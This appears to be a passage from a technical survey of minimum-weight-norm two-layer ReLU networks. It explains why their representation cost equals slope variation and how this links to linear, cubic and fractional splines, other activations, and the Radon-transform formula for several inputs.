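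For any two numbers, $|r|+|l|$ is the larger of $|r+l|$ and $|r-l|$. With $d = r-l$, the cost is therefore

$$\int \max\big(|f''(t)|,\,|d(t)|\big)\,dt .$$

This quantity is at least $S$, and it is also at least $|E|$ because $d$ has to integrate to $E$. We still need to find a $d$ for which it equals the larger of $S$ and $|E|$.

If $|E| \le S$ and $S>0$, we can take $d = (E/S)\,|f''|$. This has the right integral and is nowhere larger in size than $f''$, so the cost is $S$. If $|E|>S$, we can take any $d$ that has the same sign as $E$ throughout, is at least as large in size as $f''$ everywhere, and integrates to $E$. The cost is then $|E|$. The only remaining case is a constant function, which costs nothing. This proves the formula. (Savarese and colleagues solve the same minimisation with a Lagrange multiplier.)

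### What a straight line costs

Savarese and colleagues show that $R(f)$ exceeds the slope variation by at most twice the smallest value of $|f'|$, so the two are equal for any function that is level somewhere. The end slopes therefore matter only for functions whose slope is never zero. For example, a straight line with slope $a$ has no slope variation, but its end slopes add up to $2a$, so $R(f) = 2|a|$.

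Without a skip connection, the smallest-norm fit to two points may not be a straight line. Suppose the data are $(0,0)$ and $(1,s)$ with $s>0$. The line through them requires a weight norm of $2s$, while the single unit $s\max(0,x)$ also fits both points and requires only $s$.

| Fit | Slopes: left, middle, right | $S$ | $\lvert E\rvert$ | Cost | $f(-1)$ | $f(2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight line | $s,\ s,\ s$ | $0$ | $2s$ | $2s$ | $-s$ | $2s$ |
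| bend at 0 | $0,\ s,\ s$ | $s$ | $s$ | $s$ | $0$ | $2s$ |
| bend at 1 | $s,\ s,\ 0$ | $s$ | $s$ | $s$ | $-s$ | $s$ |
| bends at both | $s/2,\ s,\ s/2$ | $s$ | $s$ | $s$ | $-s/2$ | $3s/2$ |

No fit has a norm below $s$. Somewhere between the two points the slope must be $s$, so the slope variation is at least $(s-f'(-\infty)) + (s-f'(+\infty)) = 2s - E$. Hence $S$ and $E$ add up to at least $2s$, and the larger of them is at least $s$. A minimum-norm fit of two points at different heights is therefore never the straight line. It has slope $s$ between the points and bends at or beyond at least one of them, but the norm does not determine on which side or how far out.

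The bends reduce the weight norm because a ReLU network has to build its straight stretches out of hinge-shaped units. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) similarly observes that, for networks on a bounded interval, part of the norm has to go to units that bend at or beyond the boundary and form one of the straight pieces, and only the remaining units produce the knots.

An unpenalised skip connection removes the oddity. It can supply any straight line, so the condition on $E$ disappears from the minimisation. We can then choose $d = 0$, and the representation cost is the slope variation alone. The line through two points is now the only fit with zero representation cost. Ongie and colleagues adopt the skip connection for this reason. They point out that $\max(0,z) = \tfrac12(|z|+z)$, so every two-layer ReLU network is a sum of absolute-value units and a linear part, which the skip connection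 absorbs. Choosing $d=0$ corresponds to using only absolute-value units.

Drabik and colleagues regard the smallest weight norm needed to represent a given function of one input as a settled question, with or without a skip connection and whether or not the biases are penalised.

### Why joining the dots attains the minimum

The formula turns the search for a minimum-norm interpolant into a question about slopes. Let the data be $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ with $x_1<\dots<x_n$, and let

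$$m_i = \frac{y_{i+1}-y_i}{x_{i+1}-x_i}, \qquad i=1,\dots,n-1,$$

be the slopes of the lines that connect neighbouring points. Take any smooth function $f$ that passes through all the data. By the mean value theorem, there is a point between $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$ at which the slope of $f$ is exactly $m_i$. Reading from left to right, the slope starts at $f'(-\infty)$, takes the values $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_{n-1}$ in that order, and ends at $f'(+\infty)$. The total amount by which it changes is therefore at least

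$$|m_1 - f'(-\infty)| + \sum_{i=1}^{n-2} |m_{i+1}-m_i| + |f'(+\infty) - m_{n-1}| .$$

The linear spline that joins the data points and continues with slope $f'(-\infty)$ on the left and $f'(+\infty)$ on the right has the same end slopes as $f$, and its slope variation is exactly the sum above. By the formula for the smallest weight norm, this spline needs a norm no larger than $f$ does. So for every smooth interpolant there is a linear spline, with knots only at the data points, whose smallest weight norm is no larger. This spline can differ from the usual connect-the-dots interpolant only in its end slopes.

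The mean value theorem does not apply to functions with corners. A spline with slope 0 on the first half of an interval and slope 2 on the second half has an average slope of 1, but its slope is never 1. Savarese and colleagues therefore smooth $f$ slightly by averaging it against a narrow bell curve. Smoothing can't increase the slope variation, and it doesn't change the end slopes. If it moves the values at the data points by at most $\varepsilon$, it changes each connecting slope by at most $2\varepsilon/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest gap between inputs. The lower bound then holds up to an error proportional to $\varepsilon/\delta$, and letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero completes the proof.

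With a skip connection, the norm is smallest when the end slopes stay at $m_1$ and $m_{n-1}$. The minimum is then $T=\sum|m_{i+1}-m_i|$, and the connect-the-dots interpolant attains it.

Without a skip connection, the end slopes have to balance the two quantities in the formula, a small minimisation that Savarese and colleagues leave in the statement of their theorem. It has a simple solution. Let $E_0 = m_1+m_{n-1}$. Changing the end slopes by a total of $u$ raises the slope variation to $T+u$ and can lower $|E|$ to $|E_0|-u$ at best. The minimum norm is therefore

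$$\max\left(T,\ \tfrac12(T+|E_0|)\right).$$

In the five-point example from the introduction, the connecting slopes are 0, 1, 2 and 0, so $T = 4$, $E_0 = 0$ and the minimum norm is 4.

A strong trend in the data changes this. If we add $5x$ to every output, the connecting slopes become 5, 6, 7 and 5. $T$ is still 4 but $E_0$ is 10, and the minimum norm without a skip connection is 7. One spline that attains it has slope 2 to the left of the data and bends upwards at the first point, where the connect-the-dots interpolant does not bend. With a skip connection, the minimum norm is still 4 and there is no bend at the edge.

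### Finite networks are wide enough

The representation cost allows networks of any width, but $n-1$ hidden units are always enough for a one-input network to fit $n$ points exactly with minimum norm. Each knot of the optimal spline takes one hinge, either right-active or left-active, except that at most one knot needs both to produce the correct end slopes. With a skip connection, $n-2$ units are enough.

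Savarese and colleagues rely on a more general result, which also covers several inputs and other measures of training error. In *L1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces*, Rosset, Swirszcz and colleagues (2007) used measures to extend the lasso penalty to infinitely many candidate features, and proved that there is still a solution with only a few active features. For a neural network, each possible hidden unit is a feature. A unit's outputs at the $n$ data points form a vector of length $n$, and the network's fitted values are a weighted sum of these vectors. By Carathéodory's theorem, $n+1$ of the vectors are enough to produce the same fitted values without increasing the penalty.

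We can remove one more unit without raising the norm. Any $n+1$ vectors of length $n$ are linearly dependent, so we can move the $n+1$ output weights along some line without changing the fitted values. Until one of the weights reaches zero, the sum of their absolute values changes at a constant rate along this line, so it doesn't increase in at least one of the two directions. We move in that direction until a weight reaches zero, then remove its unit.

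So extra width beyond $n$ units can't reduce the minimum. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) obtains the same bound on the number of active units as part of a general theory of representation costs. Slope variation is the special case of that theory for a two-layer ReLU network with one input.

The theorem also applies when training uses a positive penalty $\lambda$ and does not fit the data exactly. Suppose a network minimises the training error plus $\lambda$ times its weight norm. It must have the smallest norm of any network with the same fitted values, since one with a smaller norm would have a lower total. The linear spline that joins those fitted values therefore achieves the same total. So for almost any measure of training error, at least one optimal solution is a linear spline with all its knots at the data points. With squared error and a skip connection, this is the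 slope-variation problem that Mammen and van de Geer studied in 1997.

These results concern global minima. The penalised problem is convex in the function, so every local minimum is global. But gradient descent works on the weights, and the problem is not convex in the weights, so the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches the global minimum.

### Ten points and two trained networks

Savarese and colleagues tried this on one example, fitting the same ten points with a network of 20 hidden units and another of 100. They minimised the squared error plus a weight penalty with $\lambda = 10^{-5}$. The minimum norm for these points is 4.35. Both networks reached it, which means that their weights were balanced and that no function fitting the points can be represented with a smaller norm than the ones they computed.

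The functions differed, however. Where the connect-the-dots interpolant has a corner, a trained network could change its slope gradually. One small dataset is weak evidence about training in general, but it shows that networks trained on the same data with the same penalty can reach the same norm and still make different predictions.

Such ties arise in the five-point example. Between $x=1$ and $x=2$, the connect-the-dots interpolant has slope 1, with slope 0 before and slope 2 after. If we replace this piece with the curve $(x-1)^2$, which also passes through $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$, the slope rises smoothly from 0 to 2 instead of in two jumps of 1. The slope variation is still 4, but the prediction at $x=1.5$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Two straight pieces with slopes 0.5 and 1.5, meeting at $x=1.5$, give another tie with the same prediction at that point.

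In the body of the 2019 paper, Savarese and colleagues describe the linear spline as "a" global minimum that is in general not unique, and add that networks in practice might learn much smoother functions. The abstract can give the impression that the minimum-norm fit is always the linear spline. They did not describe the full set of minimisers, which Hanin did in 2021.

They did claim a connection to a theory of prediction. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, had looked for methods that fit noisy data exactly and still predict reasonably well. One of their methods divides the input space into simplices (triangles, for two inputs) with corners at the data points, and interpolates linearly within each. With one input, this is connect-the-dots interpolation. For a smooth target function and evenly distributed inputs, they proved that the extra error caused by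 noise is at most $2/(d+2)$ times the noise variance once there are enough data, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With one input the factor is $2/3$, so the extra error stays bounded, though it does not vanish.

Belkin and colleagues conjectured that this method could help explain neural networks, but did not show that any network behaves like it. Savarese and colleagues wrote that their theorem "closes the loop", because it shows that the same predictor is a minimum-norm ReLU network.

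The ties weaken this link, because the bound is for the connect-the-dots interpolant and a trained network can end up at a different function with the same norm. Belkin and colleagues also obtained the connect-the-dots interpolant without a ReLU network, from a kernel method whose penalty is $\int (f')^2 + \kappa^2 \int f^2$, in the limit as $\kappa$ goes to zero. Penalising the squared slope leaves no ties between data points, because a straight line is the only curve between two points that minimises $\int (f')^2$. For ReLU networks, a guarantee about prediction has to hold for every function with the minimum norm, or come with an argument about which of them training produces.

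## From 2019: which activation functions give splines, and of what order

The proof that the smallest weight norm equals the slope variation relies on two properties of the ReLU. Differentiating a unit twice leaves a single spike at its knot, and stretching the unit changes only the size of that spike. In *Minimum "Norm" Neural Networks are Splines* (later revised as *The Role of Neural Network Activation Functions*), Parhi and Nowak (2019) asked which other activation functions behave like this. Their answer is essentially powers, such as $\max(0,z)^3$, which lead to splines of other degrees only if the penalty on the weights changes along with the activation.

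### Green's functions and L-splines

An operator turns one function into another. Differentiating twice, written $D^2$, is an example. A Green's function of an operator $L$ is a function $\sigma$ that $L$ turns into a point mass:

$$L\sigma = \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a spike of mass 1 at zero. The ReLU is a Green's function of $D^2$, and the step function is one of $D$. Differentiating $\max(0,x)^3$ four times gives $6\delta$, so $\max(0,x)^3/6$ is a Green's function of $D^4$.

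Adding any function in the null space of $L$ (the functions that $L$ maps to zero) to a Green's function gives another Green's function. The null space consists of the straight lines for $D^2$ and the polynomials of degree at most three for $D^4$. For example, $|x|/2$ is also a Green's function of $D^2$, because it differs from the ReLU by the line $x/2$.

An L-spline is a function that $L$ turns into a finite sum of point masses, $\sum_k a_k\delta(x-t_k)$. It therefore has the form

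$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,\sigma(x-t_k) + p(x),$$

with $p$ in the null space. Its pieces are constant for $L=D$, linear for $D^2$ and cubic for $D^4$. The formula is also that of a two-layer network with activation $\sigma$, one unit per knot, and $p$ as a generalised skip connection.

The theorem that makes this useful comes from signal processing. In *Splines are universal solutions of linear inverse problems with generalized-TV regularization*, Unser, Fageot and Ward (2016) minimise the total mass of $Lf$, written $\|Lf\|$. It equals $\int|Lf(x)|\,dx$ for a smooth function and $\sum_k|a_k|$ for an L-spline. For $L=D^2$ it is the slope variation. Parhi and Nowak describe the total mass as the continuous counterpart of the lasso penalty.

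Suppose $f$ must pass through $n$ data points, and the null space has dimension $N_0$. Unser and colleagues prove that every extreme minimiser, meaning one that is not an average of two others, is an L-spline with at most $n-N_0$ knots. Every other minimiser is an average of extreme minimisers or a limit of such averages. If $f$ only has to match the data to within some convex tolerance, the bound is $n$ knots.

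In the five-point example from the introduction, $n-N_0 = 3$. The connect-the-dots interpolant has three knots and is extreme. Another extreme minimiser, $2\max(0,x-1.5)-2\max(0,x-3)$, has only two knots. Their average, with slopes 0.5 and 1.5 between $x=1$ and $x=2$, has four knots, so it can't be extreme.

The theorem requires only that $L$ commute with shifts and have a finite-dimensional null space. If the data are exact point values, the Green's function of $L$ must also be continuous. This excludes $L=D$, whose Green's function is a step function and has no definite value at its jump. $L=D$ is allowed if each measurement averages over a small neighbourhood instead.

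### Networks also stretch their units

A spline uses shifted copies of $\sigma$. A network unit $\sigma(wx+b)$ is also stretched by $w$, and reflected if $w$ is negative. For many operators this spoils the correspondence. Take $L = 1-D^2$, which has the Green's function $e^{-|x|}/2$. Stretching the exponential and applying $L$ gives

$$L\big[e^{-|wx|}\big] = (1-w^2)\,e^{-|wx|} + 2|w|\,\delta(x).$$

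Unless $|w|=1$, the result is a spike with a smear around it, and a sum of such units is not an L-spline.

In the first version of their paper, Parhi and Nowak avoided this by fixing every hidden weight at $+1$ or $-1$. The operator then only had to commute with reflection, up to a constant factor. This admitted exponential splines, Gaussian bumps and the logistic sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, but networks in practice train their hidden weights. The revised version lets the weights vary and requires $L$ to commute with stretching, up to a factor $g(w)$:

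$$L[f(w\,\cdot)](x) = g(w)\,(Lf)(wx) \quad\text{for every } w\neq 0.$$

For $D^2$ this is the chain rule, with $g(w)=w^2$. We can now compute what $L$ does to any unit. Stretching a spike by $w$ divides its mass by $|w|$, so

$$L[\sigma(w\,\cdot+b)](x) = g(w)\,\delta(wx+b) = \frac{g(w)}{|w|}\,\delta\!\left(x+\frac bw\right).$$

Each unit produces one spike at its knot. If the knots are distinct, the total mass of $Lf$ for a network $f$ is therefore

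$$\|Lf\| = \sum_k \frac{|v_k|\,|g(w_k)|}{|w_k|}.$$

This penalty matches the activation. If the network has enough units and an unpenalised null-space term, minimising the penalty over networks that fit the data is the same problem as minimising $\|Lf\|$ over functions that fit the data. The bound on the number of knots implies that $n-N_0$ units are enough.

Stretching by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$ is the same as stretching by $w_1w_2$, so the stretching condition requires $g(w_1w_2)=g(w_1)g(w_2)$. For positive weights, the only continuous nonzero solutions are powers, $g(w)=w^\gamma$. Reflecting twice changes nothing, so $g(-1)$ is $1$ or $-1$, and the absolute value in the penalty removes this sign.

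For positive $w$, the operator $L$ maps both $\sigma(wx)$ and $w^{\gamma-1}\sigma(x)$ to the same point mass, so they can differ only by a function in the null space of $L$. If they are equal for every such $w$, then $\sigma$ is a multiple of $x^{\gamma-1}$ to the right of zero and a multiple of $|x|^{\gamma-1}$ to the left. There are also a few borderline cases in which they differ by a nonzero function in the null space. Unser (2022), in *From Kernel Methods to Neural Networks*, lists the activation $x\log|x|$, which qualifies with $\gamma=2$ because replacing $x$ with $wx$ multiplies the activation by $w$ and adds the line $(w\log w)\,x$.

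For an activation of order $\gamma$, the matching penalty is $\sum_k|v_k||w_k|^{\gamma-1}$. We can multiply $w$ and $b$ by $c$ and divide $v$ by $c^{\gamma-1}$ without changing a unit. By the rescaling argument for the ReLU, minimising this sum is then equivalent to minimising

$$\tfrac12\sum_k\left(v_k^2+|w_k|^{2\gamma-2}\right).$$

### Linear, cubic and fractional splines

| Order $\gamma$ | Activation | Splines | Penalty per unit | Unpenalised term |
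|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ReLU, leaky ReLU, $\lvert z\rvert$ | linear | $\tfrac12(v^2+w^2)$ | straight line |
| 2.5 | $\lvert z\rvert^{1.5}$ | fractional | $\tfrac12(v^2+\lvert w\rvert^3)$ | quadratic polynomial |
| 3 | $\max(0,z)^2$ | quadratic | $\tfrac12(v^2+w^4)$ | quadratic polynomial |
| 4 | $\max(0,z)^3$ | cubic | $\tfrac12(v^2+w^6)$ | cubic polynomial |

Ordinary weight decay is the matching penalty only for $\gamma=2$. This case includes the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope $\alpha$ instead of zero for negative inputs, because it equals $(1-\alpha)\max(0,z)+\alpha z$. With a skip connection, it gives the same functions as the ReLU. The penalty for a slope change of $\delta$ is $|\delta|/(1-\alpha)$ instead of $|\delta|$. Every function's penalty rises by the same factor, so the minimum-norm interpolants don't change. For the activation $|z|$, every penalty is half as large as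 for the ReLU.

A spline of fractional order bends more sharply at its knots than one of the next higher integer order, and more gently than one of the next lower. For example, a unit $|z|^{1.5}$ has a continuous slope but infinite curvature at its knot. Parhi and Nowak also list the one-sided power $\max(0,z)^{\gamma-1}$ as an activation for fractional splines, with the factor $(-1)^\gamma$ for reflection. This can't be right for non-integer $\gamma$ if the hidden weights may be negative. The fractional derivative of a real function is real, so the factor has to be $1$ or $-1$, but $(-1)^{2.5}$ is imaginary. The two-sided power avoids this problem because reflection leaves it unchanged.

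The same penalties give an estimator from statistics when the fit need not be exact. *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (2020) shows that a wide enough one-input network with the matching penalty produces the locally adaptive regression splines of Mammen and van de Geer, for polynomial splines of any order.

### A different cubic spline

For $L=D^4$, the quantity $\|Lf\|$ is the total variation of the third derivative $f'''$. Its minimisers include cubic splines, but not in general the natural cubic spline, which minimises $\int(f'')^2$. Take outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 at $x=-2,-1,0,1,2$. Here $n-N_0=1$, so a single knot is enough, and the minimiser is

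$$f(x) = 1 - 1.75x^2 + 0.75|x|^3 .$$

Its third derivative jumps from $-4.5$ to $4.5$ at zero, a variation of 9. No interpolant has less. The fourth difference of the outputs is $0-4\cdot0+6\cdot1-4\cdot0+0=6$, and for any interpolant it equals $\int B(x)f''''(x)\,dx$, where $B$ is a fixed bell-shaped function that peaks at zero with height $2/3$. The variation of $f'''$ is therefore at least $6/(2/3)=9$, and only a single jump at zero attains this.

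| Interpolant | Variation of $f'''$ | $\int_{-2}^{2}(f'')^2$ | Value at 1.5 | Value at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| least variation of $f'''$ | 9 | 31 | −0.41 | 5.5 |
| natural cubic spline | 37.7 | 13.7 | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Outside the data, the natural spline is a straight line, while the other interpolant continues as a cubic, which the penalty on $f'''$ ignores. Replacing ReLU units with cubic ones to get a smoother fit is therefore likely to make extrapolation much wilder.

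### Ordinary weight decay on cubic units

Suppose we train cubic units with ordinary weight decay anyway. Write $a$ for the coefficient of $\max(0,x-t)^3$ in the network's function. A unit that supplies it has $|v||w|^3=|a|$, and the smallest possible value of $\tfrac12(v^2+w^2)$ is then

$$2\cdot3^{-3/4}\sqrt{|a|}\;\approx\;0.88\sqrt{|a|}.$$

So weight decay penalises the square root of each jump in $f'''$. *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020) has a similar result for ReLU units: penalising $|v|^p/p+|w|^q/q$ is equivalent to penalising the unit's combined coefficient raised to the power $pq/(p+q)$. Ordinary weight decay has $p=q=2$, which gives the power 1. For a cubic unit $|w|^3$ takes the place of $|w|$, so the same calculation applies with $q=2/3$ and gives the power $1/2$. An activation of order $\gamma$ gives $2/\gamma$. (In networks made of many $L$-layer networks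 side by side, Zhang and Wang obtain a penalty with exponent $2/L$ in the same way.)

Every finite network of cubic units is a cubic spline, whatever the penalty. But weight decay depends on the sum of the square roots of the jump sizes in $f'''$, which changes which spline has the smallest penalty. Suppose one fit has a single jump of size 4 and another has two jumps of size 1.5. The second has less variation in $f'''$ (3 against 4), but the first has a smaller penalty under weight decay, because $\sqrt4=2$ and $2\sqrt{1.5}\approx2.45$. The square root also makes the problem non-convex in the function, so it can have local minima that are not global.

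The infinite-width limit also stops being meaningful. Splitting one jump into $K$ equal parts multiplies its penalty by $\sqrt K$, so a curve whose third derivative varies continuously has an infinite penalty. For orders below 2, splitting lowers the penalty instead. At $\gamma=1.5$ the exponent is $4/3$, and splitting a unit into $K$ parts divides its penalty by $K^{1/3}$. A wide enough network can then represent any of its functions with almost no penalty, so weight decay no longer favours one interpolant over another.

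### Trained networks with matched penalties

Parhi and Nowak tested the theory by training networks to minimise the squared error plus $10^{-5}$ times the matching penalty. They used AdaGrad, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. For each order they tried a one-sided activation and a symmetric one, and compared the results with a spline from standard software.

For $D^2$, the penalty was about 137 for the software's linear spline and for both networks. The networks had extra knots, so they were different minimisers from the spline, as were the networks of Savarese and colleagues. For $D^4$, the penalty was about 79 in all three cases, and Parhi and Nowak report that both networks matched the software's cubic spline to floating-point precision.

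They then trained the one-sided cubic network by gradient descent without any penalty, and it learned a visibly different curve. When they restored the penalty, it learned the cubic spline again. This is a single demonstration with one activation and one dataset, and it doesn't establish what happens with ReLU units.

The exact match in the cubic case can't hold for all data. The software puts the knots at data points, leaving out the two outermost points at each end. With inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, it places its one knot at 2. The bell-shaped function $B$ for these inputs peaks at about 2.14, so the minimiser has its knot there, whatever the outputs. The software's spline has about 2 per cent more variation in $f'''$ than necessary, a difference that would be hard to see on a plot.

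### Sigmoid, tanh and GELU

Scaling a sigmoid's input changes its shape, from a gentle ramp to something close to a step, and no change in $v$ can undo this. Fixing the hidden weights avoids the problem. With weights of $\pm1$, Parhi and Nowak derive an operator for the logistic sigmoid and call the resulting functions sigmoidal splines. As the sigmoid gets steeper, it approaches the step function and its operator approaches $D$. They exclude tanh and arctan because the two-sided Laplace transform they use does not exist for these functions. Excluding tanh is only a technicality, since $\tanh(z/2)$ is twice the logistic sigmoid at $z$, minus 1.

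Unser uses Fourier transforms instead, and his list of activations includes both functions. His theorem also covers kernel methods. If we measure $Lf$ by its total mass, some minimiser is a two-layer network with at most $n-N_0$ units, plus a polynomial. If we measure it by its squared integral, the minimiser is unique and is a sum of fixed bumps centred on the data. With one input and $L=D^2$, these two choices give the linear spline and the natural cubic spline. The unpenalised term depends on how fast the activation grows, so sigmoids need only a constant, while the ReLU needs an affine skip connection.

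There are two reasons for caution with sigmoids. First, all of Unser's hidden weights have length one, which is harmless for powers but makes all sigmoid units in the theorem equally steep. Second, the operator for the logistic sigmoid multiplies the amplitude of a wave of high frequency $\omega$ by roughly $e^{\pi\omega}/(2\pi)$, whereas $D^2$ multiplies it by $\omega^2$. Growth this fast appears to violate one of Unser's conditions, which requires $L$ to turn every smooth, rapidly decaying function into an integrable one.

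*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) deals with varying steepness directly. It allows a unit at every scale $s>0$ and normalises it as

$$\sigma_s(z) = \frac{\sigma(sz)}{s},$$

so that its steepest slope stays about the same. The cost of a function is the smallest total output weight with which these normalised units can represent it. In the original parameters, with biases in a suitable range, a unit $v\,\sigma(wx+b)$ then costs $|v||w|$. For the ReLU the scale makes no difference, but for other activations the shape changes with $s$ and approaches a limit at each end. GELU and SiLU, in the table below, are smooth relatives of the ReLU.

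| Activation | Limit as $s\to0$ | Limit as $s\to\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | ReLU |
| GELU, SiLU | $z/2$ | ReLU |
| tanh | $z$ | $0$ |

A minimum-norm interpolant still exists, and with two layers it needs at most $n$ units, but some of these may be limiting units. A GELU problem can therefore have a solution that contains exact ReLU units. Finite GELU networks can approximate this solution arbitrarily closely but cannot reproduce it exactly.

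*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* also proves that the costs for GELU, SiLU and several similar activations are within constant factors of the ReLU cost. With one input, the constant for GELU comes from the total variation of a unit's slope, which starts at 0, dips to $-0.129$, rises to $1.129$ and settles at 1, for a total of about 1.516. Let $T$ be the slope variation of the connect-the-dots interpolant. With a skip connection, ReLU units obtained as limits of GELU units can fit the data at cost $T$, so the minimum GELU cost is at most $T$. The fit that attains this minimum has slope variation of at most $1.516\,T$, so it can't contain a spike like the one in the introduction, though it need not be a linear spline.

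Tanh is not one of the equivalent activations. A tanh unit has a continuous slope, and its infinitely steep limit contributes nothing, so every function with finite norm has a continuous slope. A linear spline with even one corner therefore has infinite norm.

For GELU networks, weight decay is not the same as this cost, because we can't rescale a unit's two weights to balance them without changing its output. To imitate a sharp bend with slope change 1, a GELU unit might use $w=10$ and $v=0.1$. The product $|v||w|$ is then 1, but the weight-decay penalty $\tfrac12(v^2+w^2)$ is about 50. With $w=v=1$ the penalty is 1, and the bend is ten times as wide. Weight decay therefore rounds off a GELU network's corners by an amount that depends on the units in which we measure $x$ and $y$.

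## From 2019: several inputs and more layers

Networks in practice rarely have only one input. With $d$ inputs, a hidden unit computes $v\max(0,\, w\cdot x-b)$, where $w$ and $x$ are lists of $d$ numbers and $w\cdot x$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The rescaling argument still holds, so the unit adds at least $|v|\,\|w\|$ to the weight norm, where $\|w\|$ is the length of $w$. But the unit now bends wherever $w\cdot x=b$ instead of at a single point. These points form a line for two inputs, a plane for three, and in general a hyperplane, which extends across the input space without end.

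With one input, we could replace a bend between two data points by bends at those points, and the function changed only in between. With several inputs, units with the same direction $w$ add up to a function of the single number $w\cdot x$, so we can still shift their creases until each one passes through a data point. But the data don't determine which directions to use, and a crease through one data point also bends the function far away from it.

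### Five points in the plane

Call the two inputs $p$ and $q$. Suppose the output is 1 at the origin and 0 at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Joining neighbouring points with flat triangles, the obvious counterpart of joining the dots, gives $1-|p|-|q|$. With a skip connection, as in most of what follows, its representation cost is 4. A function made of two flat pieces that meet along a diagonal also fits the data and has a lower representation cost.

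| Fit | Cost | Value at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | Value at $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1-\lvert p\rvert-\lvert q\rvert$ | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| $1-\lvert p+q\rvert$ | 2.83 | 0 | 1 |
| $1-\lvert p-q\rvert$ | 2.83 | 1 | 0 |
| average of the two roofs | 2.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No fit costs less than 2.83. To see this, add up a function's values at the four outer points and subtract four times its value at the origin. The result is $-4$ for every interpolant and 0 for every affine function. For a unit with $v=1$ and $\|w\|=1$, it is

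$$\max(0,|w_1|-|b|)+\max(0,|w_2|-|b|)\;\le\;|w_1|+|w_2|\;\le\;\sqrt2 .$$

The output weights must therefore have a total size of at least $4/\sqrt2\approx2.83$. Only creases along the two diagonals reach this bound, so the minimum-norm interpolants are the two roofs and their weighted averages.

Savarese and colleagues wanted to know whether their link to Belkin and colleagues' interpolation within simplices holds with more inputs. It doesn't in this example, because no minimum-norm interpolant matches the flat triangles.

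### A bump that rules out the natural guess

Slope variation is the integral of $|f''|$, so a natural guess for several inputs is an integral of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. This integral is infinite even for a single unit, because the unit's crease has infinite area. We can correct this by integrating over a ball of radius $r$, dividing by the area of a flat cross-section through the centre ($\pi r^2$ for three inputs), and letting $r$ grow. When all output weights are positive, the function is convex, and Savarese and colleagues proved that integrating the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues in this way gives the right cost, up to the usual correction for straight lines. They also found a counterexample to using the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values when the output weights have both signs.

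Take the tent $\max(0,1-|t|)$, which has a cost of 4 because its slope changes by 1, $-2$ and 1. Put $t=w\cdot x$ and average over all directions $w$. For three inputs, the result at distance $r$ from the origin is

$$h(r)=\begin{cases}1-r/2 & r\le1\\ 1/(2r) & r\ge1.\end{cases}$$

This is a round bump of height 1, and its cost is 4, the same as for the tent. Its second derivatives shrink like $1/r^3$, so their integral over a ball grows only like $\log r$. This integral divided by $\pi r^2$ goes to zero, so the proposed formula assigns the bump a cost of zero, whichever norm of the Hessian we use. Shifted and rescaled bumps can fit any finite dataset, so under this formula every such dataset could be fitted at zero cost.

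### The Radon transform

Ongie and colleagues found the correct formula later in 2019. They start from the Laplacian $\Delta f$, the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate direction. A unit with $\|w\|=1$ has a Laplacian of zero except on its crease, where it is a spike of mass $v$. If an infinitely wide network has output weights with density $\alpha(w,b)$, its Laplacian at a point $x$ adds up the weights of all creases through that point:

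$$\Delta f(x)=\int_{\|w\|=1}\alpha(w,\,w\cdot x)\,dw .$$

To find the cost of $f$, we have to recover $\alpha$ from these sums. Computed tomography involves a closely related problem, in which a scanner measures the total absorption of X-rays along many lines and a computer reconstructs the image. The tool in both cases is the Radon transform, which integrates a function over every hyperplane:

$$\operatorname{Rad}f(w,b)=\int_{w\cdot x=b}f(x)\,ds(x).$$

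When $d$ is odd, and $f$ is smooth and decays fast enough for the integrals to exist, the representation cost with a skip connection is

$$R_{\text{skip}}(f)=\frac{1}{2(2\pi)^{d-1}}\int_{\|w\|=1}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left|\frac{\partial^{\,d+1}}{\partial b^{\,d+1}}\operatorname{Rad}f(w,b)\right|db\,dw .$$

For $d=1$, a hyperplane is a point and the only directions are $+1$ and $-1$. The Radon transform is then $f$ or its mirror image, and the inner integral equals the slope variation in both cases. Adding the two integrals and multiplying by the constant $\tfrac12$ gives the slope variation, as it should.

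For even $d$, the derivative becomes an operator that depends on the function's values at all offsets $b$. ReLU networks are neither smooth nor integrable over hyperplanes, so Ongie and colleagues extend the definition by testing $f$ against smooth functions. For a finite network with distinct creases and unit-length $w_k$, the extended formula gives $\sum_k|v_k|$. Ongie and colleagues prove that the formula equals the representation cost for every function.

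Without a skip connection, the minimum norm needed to represent $f$ has no equally simple formula. It is at least the larger of $R_{\text{skip}}(f)$ and $2\|g\|$, and at most their sum, where $g$ is the average gradient of $f$ far from the origin. With one input, it always equals the lower bound. For example, it is 2 for both $|x|$ and $|x|+x$, because we can choose hinges that produce the extra $x$ without increasing the norm. But it is 4 for $|p|+q$, because hinges in the direction of $p$ can't produce a slope in the direction of $q$.

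The cost is also not the norm of any kernel method. If two units have different directions and a cost of 1 each, their sum and their difference both have a cost of 2. In a kernel method, the squared norms of the sum and the difference would have to add up to $2(1^2+1^2)=4$, but here the squared costs add up to $2^2+2^2=8$.

### Smooth functions and creases that end

The number of derivatives in the formula grows with the number of inputs, $d$. For odd $d$, Ongie and colleagues show that a function has finite cost if it and all its derivatives up to order $d+1$ have finite integrals in absolute value. The highest order is therefore two for one input and four for three. This condition is not necessary. For odd $d\ge3$, bumps of the form $(1-r^2)^k$, cut off to zero outside the unit ball, have finite cost exactly when $k\ge(d+1)/2$. With $k=2$, the cost is about 46 for three inputs and infinite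 for five. An infinitely differentiable bump, such as $e^{-1/(1-r^2)}$ inside the ball and zero outside, has finite cost in every odd dimension.

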